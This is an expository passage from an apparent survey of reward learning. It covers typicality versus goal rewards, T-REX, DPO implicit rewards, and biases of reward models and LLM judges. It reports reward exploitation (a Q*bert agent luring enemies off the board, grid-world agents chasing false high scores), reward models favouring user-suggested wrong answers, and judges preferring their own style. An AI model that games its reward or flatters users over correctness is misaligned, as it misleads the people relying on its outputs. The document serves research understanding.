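The prize is worth −0.118 + 2.197 = 2.079. Q for the left corridor is −0.105 − 2.197, or about −2.303, the same as for the right corridor. The corridor itself is therefore worth nothing, and the demonstrator prefers it only because of the prize. If a builder swapped the corridors, an agent with the recovered reward would change direction.

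The accuracy of the result depends on the anchors. If the learner wrongly assumed a one-point penalty for leaving A without the prize, it would assign a value of 1.079 to the prize and 1 to the left corridor. This reward predicts the demonstrator's choices in the original building just as well, but it wrongly assigns part of the prize's value to the corridor.

In simulations with a correct anchor, the rewards GenPQR recovered had a correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards when it learned from 200 runs, and 0.73 when it learned from 2,500 runs in which the anchor action was more common. Records of outcomes provide evidence about the goal that behavior alone doesn't contain. In a test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 runs that recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but no actions, cut the squared error from 0.443 to 0.210.

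### When a familiarity score is enough

The second step is often unnecessary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the recovered reward. In the original two-room game, always going left beats always going right by 2.197 points under both the goal reward and the typicality reward. The two rewards give different margins only after the corridors are swapped.

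So if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the environment doesn't change, a typicality reward can rank policies correctly, including ones that do better than the demonstrator. This requires no anchors and no theory of what the demonstrator wants. If the bridge never closed, a delivery company could use such a reward to choose between Bridge Road and Mill Lane without knowing why the courier preferred one of them.

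However, the guarantee applies only to the exact log probability, not to coarser scores such as RED's. It also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally. The log probabilities of rare actions are hard to estimate, because a small error in a probability near zero greatly changes its logarithm. Engineers may set a minimum probability to keep the estimates stable. Two routes that the courier never took could then both receive that minimum, even if only one leads to the customer.

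## Do comparisons reveal goals better than demonstrations do?

Comparisons usually contain more evidence about a goal than demonstrations do, because they show which of two attempts is better and can include attempts that no competent person would make. But a reward model trained on comparisons can still learn to reward typical behavior, for example when people judge whether each decision was sensible instead of what the attempt achieved.

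### Learning from poor attempts

The Bradley-Terry model, introduced earlier for pairs of answers, also covers attempts with many steps if each attempt's score is its total reward over all the steps. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's choices as probable as possible. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) still describes this as the standard approach to reward modeling.

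Suppose a new courier's morning trip usually takes 30 minutes, sometimes takes 16, and once took 10. A typicality reward learned from these trips would favor the 30-minute one. A dispatcher who ranks the trips by quality puts them in the opposite order, which fits a reward that subtracts a point per minute. That reward would score an untried eight-minute ferry trip even higher. The ranking also rules out the constant reward, and it rules out the reversed goal if we assume that the dispatcher prefers better deliveries. But it doesn't show why the better trips were better. If traffic was lighter on the fast mornings, a reward for empty roads would fit the ranking just as well.

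In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent trained on a learned reward can outperform the best demonstration used to learn it. Their method, T-REX, started from 12 complete plays of each of eight Atari games. A computer agent produced the plays at different early stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by score. They then trained a neural network to give more total reward to clips from higher-ranked plays. Its input was only the screen, with the score and number of lives hidden. Last, they trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

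| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. A form of behavior cloning did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

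These scores overstate how well the rewards captured the games. In Q*bert, the learned reward was poor at predicting the scores of plays better than the demonstrations. The agent got its very high score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward favored long, close games. Brown and colleagues also chose most of their training clips so that the clip from the better play never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. They note that this encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on, so part of the reward may measure only how far the player has got.

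The main results used rankings based on the true score. When crowd workers compared the plays instead, their majority judgments agreed with the score on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues used no judgments, assumed that a learning agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, and got mostly comparable results. The mornings of the courier's first weeks on the job could be ranked the same way, as long as the later ones really were better.

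### When people judge decisions instead of results

Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to clips of behavior means assuming that people add up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, doubt that people do this. In a task where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, one clip might show two steps toward the goal and another two steps away from it. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the first.

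Knox and colleagues propose that people compare how far each action fell short of the best one available. An action's advantage under optimal play measures this shortfall, and is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Their model of choice is the Bradley-Terry model with advantages in place of rewards. A learner that fits the usual reward-based version to such choices will therefore learn the advantage and treat it as a reward.

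As shown earlier, a soft-optimal agent's advantage equals λ log π(a|s), so the learned function is again a log-policy. Here π is the soft-optimal policy for the judge's goal, not the policy that produced the clips, so the learned function can favor behavior better than any in the data. But like the typicality rewards for demonstrations, it depends on the consequences that actions had in one particular environment.

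The two-room game shows the effect. The left corridor leads to room A, and leaving A is worth 2.197 points. One judge adds up the reward in each clip, while the other rates the decisions. The table gives the probability that each judge prefers the first clip.

| Comparison | Judge who adds up reward | Judge who rates decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Going left or going right | 50% | 90% |
| Leaving A or leaving B | 90% | 50% |
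| A whole run through A or through B | 90% | 90% |

From the first judge's choices, the learner infers that leaving A is worth 2.197 points more than leaving B and that the corridors are worth the same. From the second judge's choices, it infers that the left corridor is worth 2.197 points more than the right one and that the rooms are worth the same. This second reward is the typicality reward again, and it sends the agent away from room A after a builder swaps the corridors.

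Whole runs through the original building can't distinguish the two rewards, because both judges give the same answers. But the learner could also show the judges whole runs through the swapped building. Both would prefer the run that goes right and reaches A, and the answers from the two buildings together give the goal reward. The judges can compare simulated clips, so nobody has to demonstrate anything in the swapped building.

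If the environment stays the same, using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless. The best action in every state earns zero and any mistake earns less, so an agent does best by never making a mistake. Knox and colleagues found that agents even learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because an action's immediate score already included its later consequences. In 90 small grid worlds, they shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored zero. Agents that treated these scores as rewards then did just as well as agents that took the highest-scoring action.

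The learned scores are not exact, which causes problems. Adding the same number to every step doesn't change a comparison between clips of equal length, so the choices don't determine that number. If the learned reward gives the courier an extra point at every junction, driving around the block all day earns more than delivering the parcel. If every loop has a negative total, an agent will end the task even when it should keep going, as on a patrol.

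Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those, the better way was the one predicted from the bias toward or against finishing. Adding clips that continue past the end of a task, where nothing happens and the reward is zero, moved the best scores closer to zero but did not remove the problem.

In these experiments, a simulated judge made all the choices by rating decisions. The experiments show the effects of the mistake, but not how often real people's choices lead to it. In an earlier study, Knox and others found that the decision-rating model fits people's choices better than the reward-adding one.

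Knox and colleagues also use the idea to explain the common practice of training a chatbot to maximize the score of its next reply while ignoring the rest of the conversation. This would be shortsighted if the score were a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes what the judge expects to follow. Such a score would become outdated if users began to respond differently.

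### Implicit rewards and surface wording

A language model trained on comparisons can also serve as its own reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer y to a prompt x by exp(r(x,y)/β), then divides by a number Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

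r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts the first term, the *implicit reward*, into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains π on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. An answer whose probability stays at 10% scores zero. One whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% scores β ln 10, or about 2.3β, although it is still rare. The implicit reward can therefore favor unusual answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has this form for some policy π, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof doesn't cover how a trained network will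 score answers it has never seen.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which calculate a score from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that encodes the prompt and answer. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same comparisons with the same objective.

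In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. When Razin and colleagues reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

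Guessing would have scored 50%, so training must have pushed the reworded answers in the wrong direction. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. Making "Yes" more probable takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, such as "Certainly", and making "No" less probable gives some to "Never". Explicit scores don't have to sum to 1. If the hidden representations stay fixed, a training step raises the score of any new answer whose representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's, whatever its wording. Razin and colleagues also prove that, with fixed representations and one-token answers, an implicit model never does better than guessing on pairs of tokens that were missing from its training data.

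They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better answer higher.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
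| Math | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the implicit models trained on chat did better than the explicit ones on math and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The explicit models also lost almost nine points when the chat answers were reworded or translated. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that every different string is a new state for a language model, so even a slight rewording can take a reward model outside its training data.

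Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse than explicit ones because they must learn to write good answers in order to recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit models identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but produced no correct routes. So an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them.

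### Rewards from next-token prediction

DPO still needs comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive a reward from a language model without any. They treat the model's raw output scores as long-run values and obtain an *endogenous reward* for each token:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, s' is the text with that token added, and α is a noise constant like λ. This is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for a soft-optimal demonstrator. Over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for the first:

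r(answer) = α log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt)

For any two answers to the same prompt, the endogenous reward is higher for the one the language model is more likely to write. This is a pure typicality reward, with the language model as the reference policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers common in the training data will tend to score higher.

Changed dynamics matter less here than for the courier, because adding a token to a text always has the same immediate effect. The theory's weak point is its assumption that the training text came from soft-optimal writers, since people also write down their mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. If the training text reflected that even split, an endogenous reward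 would score the misconception as highly as the truth.

The endogenous reward nevertheless chose the better answer in 70.2% of the answer pairs in a benchmark, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. On the hardest pairs, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while the purpose-built models scored between 37.7% and 56.1%. The probabilities came from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the reference behavior was closer to a trained assistant's than to an average writer's.

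Changing the instructions also changes the reference behavior. With instructions for academic answers, the reward agreed with 76.9% of preferences in an academic dataset and 52.6% in an entertainment dataset. With instructions for entertainment, it agreed with 30.4% of the academic preferences and 72.1% of the entertainment ones. A typicality reward can evidently judge responses well if its reference policy behaves in the preferred way.

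Li and colleagues also further trained a math model with its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They warn that such training could amplify a model's existing biases, since it may reward false or harmful answers that fit the model's learned patterns.

They concede that even complete knowledge of the writers' policy wouldn't reveal the true reward. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the idea, argues that the ambiguity disappears because only one of the rewards that fit the data has the smallest possible size. But the preference for small rewards comes from the designer, not the text, as does Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among rewards.

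Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found much less information about quality in rewards of this type. They fine-tuned language models on examples of summaries, translations and math solutions, then checked whether the resulting rewards correlated with standard measures of quality. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 for ordinary next-token training, and between 0.17 and 0.65 for an inverse reinforcement learning method that also trained on some of the model's own attempts.

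Wulfmeier and colleagues think the model's own attempts helped because they gave the method poor examples to contrast with the good ones. In effect, the method received comparisons that no one had to make. But the measures for summaries and translations count overlap with a reference text, so they partly reward resemblance. The correlation was lowest, at 0.17, for math, which was measured by whether the final answer was correct. The near-zero results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because that benchmark compared answers to the same prompt, while Wulfmeier and colleagues correlated scores across different prompts, where the V(prompt) term doesn't cancel.

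A log probability can reflect a goal more directly when someone supplies the right answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rewards that score a model's reasoning by how probable that reasoning makes a known reference answer. The formula still measures typicality, but whoever supplied the reference answer has already decided what counts as success.

### Training a new agent from scratch

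If a reward captures a goal, a new agent trained on it should be able to learn that goal, whether the reward came from comparisons or demonstrations. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this for rewards learned from comparisons. In the method it studied, an agent trains on a reward model while a judge compares clips of the agent's behavior, and the judge's choices keep updating the reward model. The agent may do well because it received the right corrections at the right times, even if the final reward no longer contains them. GAIL's final reward is an extreme case, since it scored both of the courier's roads equally.

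McKinney and colleagues froze the final learned reward, trained a new agent on it from a random start, and scored that agent by the true reward. A simulated judge made the comparisons, following the Bradley-Terry model. On the simulated cheetah, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the first agent trained longer, it did better but the new agents did worse.

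The likely reason is that a well-trained first agent produces mostly good clips, so the judge makes few of the comparisons an untrained agent needs, which show how to get from bad behavior to good. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and saw no significant effect of this kind in a simple grid world.

Reward models failed for a different reason in another grid world, which had two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely went outside, so the judge saw few clips from there, and some reward models wrongly gave high scores to outside squares. Some new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the false high scores shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the first one.

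Training a new agent on the learned reward is a good test because it removes the first agent's history. A goal doesn't depend on how an agent behaved earlier, so a reward that encodes the goal should also correctly score the clumsy behavior every new agent starts with. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy, not a reward function. T-REX includes this test automatically because it finishes learning the reward before its agent starts training.

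A good reward can fail the test if the new agent explores too little to learn from it. When researchers know the true reward, they can check for this by training another agent on it.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that the reward encodes a goal, because in the original two-room building even the typicality reward would lead a new agent to room A. Researchers can solve this problem by changing the environment before they retrain, as Fu and colleagues did when they disabled two of the simulated ant's legs.

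## Do reward models for language judge quality or familiarity?

In mazes and simulated robots, researchers can tell a goal reward from a typicality reward by changing the environment before they train a new agent. For reward models that score text, they can change the questions so that the best answer no longer resembles the answers that usually win. In these tests, the models' scores depend substantially on quality but also on familiarity, and the balance varies widely between tests.

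The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*. A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A rule that always picks the answer with the lowest perplexity uses a typicality reward, the average log probability per token.

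### Training on one kind of question and testing on another

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) created 69 distribution shifts, each a pair of datasets. For each pair, they trained a reward model on one dataset to choose which of two answers better follows an instruction, then tested it on the other dataset. Their main reward model started from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters.

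Some results looked like evidence of a goal reward. After training only on Python programming problems, the reward model picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. It seemed to have learned something as general as "follow the instruction".

Other pairs of datasets tested whether the reward model had instead learned something that usually accompanies following instructions. In one simplified example, the instructions are to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capital letters, even though doing so would earn $100. The reward model often preferred the disobedient answer in cases like this. It also favored answers that repeated common misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that it preferred answers that sounded like a person writing on the internet, whether or not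 they followed the instructions.

They then compared the reward model with a rule that picks the answer with lower perplexity under the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%. Two judges who were each right 66% of the time and erred independently would agree on 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%. Some extra agreement is expected, because the same datasets may be easy for both. But the reward model was also much more likely to be wrong when the rule was wrong.

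This overlap needs an explanation, because nothing in a reward model's design favors predictable text. Its last layer starts with random weights, and it would have learned the opposite preferences if Clymer and colleagues had swapped the labels for good and bad answers.

The examples the rule got wrong were probably not too hard for the network. When Clymer and colleagues trained the same network directly on the test type of question, it got nearly everything right on most datasets. Its accuracy with that training had almost no correlation with its accuracy without it.

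A simpler explanation is that the reward model learned the low-perplexity rule as a shortcut. The rule often worked in the training data, picking the correct answer 78% of the time for the broad shifts, such as programming to history, and 67% of the time for the shifts designed to expose failures. Correct answers tend to be more predictable because there are fewer ways to be right than wrong. But if the model had learned this shortcut, it should have relied on the rule most after training on data where the rule worked best. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.2 between the rule's accuracy on the training data and the model's reliance on it.

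Finally, Clymer and colleagues suggest that networks more readily learn features that were common in their original training text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone. Text with these features tends to have low perplexity, so the reward model would resemble the rule without using perplexity. They consider their evidence for this weak. If the suggestion is right, the reward model favors a familiar kind of speaker rather than familiar wording, and a helpful answer in unusual wording could still score well.

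Larger models did better on the broad shifts but, on average, no better on the shifts designed to expose failures. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule. The models differed in size by no more than a factor of ten, and the largest is small by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about today's systems.

### Common words and familiar styles

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* provides more direct evidence that the original language model affects the scores. It used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most of the models gave higher scores to more common words, but pleasant words are both common in English and good answers to this question.

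When the analysis controlled for how pleasant the words were, the preference for common words became weaker for positive questions and slightly more widespread for the negative one.

| Question asks for | Models favoring common words | After controlling for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

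So pleasantness explains much of the effect for "best" and "greatest", but not for "worst". The paper suggests that information about word frequency carries over from the original language model into the reward model. But reward models usually score answers longer than one word, so these results don't show how much that information affects the scores of ordinary paragraphs.

If a reward model's scores still reflect the language model it was built on, reward models built on different language models should favor different answers. According to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

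Lineage mattered more when Malik and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning. They trained the language model Tulu 3 with 17 different reward models. Reward models that shared Tulu 3's lineage and had at least decent benchmark scores mostly led to similar performance. Those built from a different starting point led to much worse performance, even when they scored at the top of the benchmark. Reward models favoring their own family's style could contribute to this gap, but so could their judging the kinds of answers that family writes more accurately.

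Fein and colleagues tested for such tastes in five reward models, including some of the strongest available. They first calculated how predictable each answer was to a language model m:

s_m(y|x) = log p_m(y|x) / (length of y in bytes)

They then subtracted the median of the same measure across nine other language models. A high result means m predicts the answer better than the other models do, as would happen if the answer were written in m's style. They compared this difference with the reward for 4,800 answers from a dataset of answers by 24 language models.

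The correlations were statistically clear but usually weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in size depending on the reward model. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. For some individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation. Some correlations were negative, so reward models give certain styles lower scores as well as giving others higher ones.

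Because Fein and colleagues subtract the median, their measure detects a preference for one model's style but not a preference for text that is predictable to every language model. It also doesn't hold quality constant. If one language model writes better answers than the others, even a perfectly fair reward model would give higher scores to text in that language model's style.

### How human taste gets into the scores

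Some of the preference for familiar text may come from the people who supply the comparisons. Psychologists have long known that people tend to prefer things they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text *typicality bias*. Their model adds a bonus for typicality, α log π_ref(y|x), to an answer's true usefulness, r_true(x,y).

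Their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, mean that if one of two equally correct answers was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness mark rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47, which would turn an even chance into about 59%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because these pairs weren't matched for correctness and better answers may be more predictable. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so not all of the preferences are human.

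**From a mild taste to a narrow model.** Reinforcement learning can turn this preference into a loss of variety. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Including the typicality credit in r adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. This gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

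If several answers are equally useful, the choice among them depends only on π_ref^γ, the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. When γ is above 1, likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones become rarer. For example, if someone asks for a joke and the base model would choose among three equally good ones with different probabilities, the most likely joke becomes even more likely.

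| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias, γ = 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| γ = 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| γ = 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

This can happen even if the raters judge quality correctly. The jokes are equally good, so typicality acts as a tiebreaker, and optimization applies it every time. In the extreme case, called *mode collapse*, a model gives nearly the same answer again and again.

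The estimate of 0.57 for α needs to be divided by the answer's length in tokens before it goes into the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log probabilities averaged over the tokens of an answer, whereas γ applies to the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens and a penalty weight β of 0.1, dividing by 100 gives γ = 1.057, while using 0.57 directly would give γ = 6.7.

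Even the smaller exponent can have a large effect on long answers. Suppose two equally useful answers of 100 tokens differ by 0.5 in average log probability per token. The typicality credit multiplies the odds in favor of the more predictable answer by exp(0.57 × 0.5/0.1), or about 17. This assumes that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly and that training reaches the theoretical optimum, neither of which may be true of real systems.

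Collecting more comparisons wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) shows that, in its model of biased annotators, preference labels determine each annotator's bias only up to an offset common to all of them. Labels can show that one rater likes a certain style more than another does, but a taste that all raters share equally can't be distinguished from quality. The designer has to set the offset by relying on the reference policy or by imposing a requirement on the outputs. Separate correctness ratings, like those Zhang and colleagues used, supply some of the missing information.

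A lack of variety also doesn't prove typicality bias. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, against how often two people's answers do. Before fine-tuning, three of four language models gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, so some models' answers varied more than people's.

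These models learned by imitating people's answers, not from preferences. Skobelev and colleagues point out that no amount of preference data removes distortions built into the preference objective, such as typicality bias. More data helps a model find the objective's optimum, which favors typical answers.

### When a language model is the judge

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare answers. These judges tend to favor their own answers, and Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that this is largely a preference for predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and asked eight language models to judge pairs that included their own answers.

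GPT-4 had the largest bias toward its own answers. Its judgments matched people's in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where people preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 rated its own answer higher.

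The gap of 52 percentage points may overstate GPT-4's favoritism, because people preferred its answers in 88% of the decided pairs. Any judge who knew that these answers were usually better would tend to disagree with people on the other 12%, where some votes were probably careless or arbitrary.

To find the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which is lower for text a model finds more predictable. In each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose a given answer. People's choices serve as a control, because if predictable answers are better, people should also choose them more often. Four of the six judges for which perplexity was available clearly preferred predictable answers more strongly than people did. Additional tests on Llama models gave the same result.

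At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that these judges favor their own writing because it is predictable to them, not because they recognize it as theirs. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. They found that the disagreements in the GPT-4 cases they examined were often about style, as with the blue items, and suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies.

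*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists other factors that researchers have linked to self-preference, including a model's ability to recognize its own text. The paper describes an attempt to reduce the bias by addressing response style and the data used in post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Post-training makes models' own writing more predictable, so it may also make them prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, following them from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning.

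Each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Each also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, and the researchers measured how its choices varied with how surprising each story was, adjusting for length. A negative number in the table's last column means the judge tends to choose the more predictable story. For example, −0.057 means the chance of choosing a story falls by 5.7 percentage points when its average surprise per token rises by one natural-log unit.

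| Model | Surprise of its stories, compared with the base model's | Its lean as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr after DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 |

Training made the stories more predictable but barely changed the judging. For a typical pair, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points for the most dissimilar pairs.

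This is compatible with the earlier result. Wataoka and colleagues compared finished models with people, whereas *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared post-trained models with their own base models. A judge could have acquired its preference for predictable text before post-training, and the OLMo-2 base model did have a slight preference of this kind, though the Zephyr base model had none. The study also doesn't test self-preference, because no judge read stories written by its own model family.

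Each pair also combined stories from two stages of training, and the later stories were more predictable. So a judge who liked the later stories for their polish would appear to like predictability. The study didn't detect the growth it tested for, and this result isn't presented as evidence of which way the judges lean.

Training had clearer effects on other judgments. When asked which story was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order, although both base models did. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, the opposite of what a preference for familiar text would produce. When asked which story was "better", every judge reliably preferred the unscrambled version.

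### Scoring chains of reasoning

Mathematical problems have checkable answers, which makes it easier to tell whether a reward model is scoring correctness or the appearance of a good solution. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reported that removing the problem statement hardly changed reward models' scores for worked solutions, while changing numbers within a solution had a much larger effect. The scores seem to depend heavily on whether a solution is consistent with itself, and much less on whether it solves the given problem.

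Part of this has an innocent explanation, because solutions often restate the problem's quantities, and a reader who saw only the solution could reconstruct much of the question. Pairing a good solution with the wrong question is a more telling test. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* ran a similar test on story judges. When asked which story was "better", they chose the story written for the right prompt over one written for another prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

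Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. A 2026 study found that these step-level models ignored rewording but missed many logical faults. The first result suggests that they don't rely on familiar phrasing. But if a faulty step scores about as well as a sound one, the score doesn't depend on whether the argument is valid either. The models may be recognizing the general form of a competent solution, a more abstract kind of familiarity that tests based on rewording or perplexity can miss.

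Reward models can also reject correct solutions because of their length. Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems and generated an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer correct answer, averaging 477 words instead of 171. An older reward model preferred the long correct answers to the incorrect ones but did no better than chance when the correct answers were short. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

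Hedging had a larger effect. Across four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the test included only questions they got right without the suggestion. A preference for low perplexity isn't needed to explain any of these results. A reward model can have the information to pick the correct answer and still prefer a wrong one because of how the answers are presented.

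### How often familiarity is a good guide

The more familiar answer is often the correct one. On the training data for the broad shifts in GENIES, the low-perplexity rule picked the correct answer 78% of the time without learning anything about instructions. But ChatGPT wrote many of the incorrect answers, so the figure may partly reflect how Clymer and colleagues built the datasets.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried to separate predictability from quality but couldn't. The comparison needed pairs of equally good stories by the same model, one more predictable than the other. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", but a paragraph later the river has been erased from the map.

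The two researchers then rated eight pairs without knowing how each story had been produced. They rated the more predictable story better in six pairs, so a judge that always chose it would mostly have agreed with them. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs from one model are too few to measure how closely predictability and quality are linked, but they show why a correlation between reward and predictability doesn't prove a bias.

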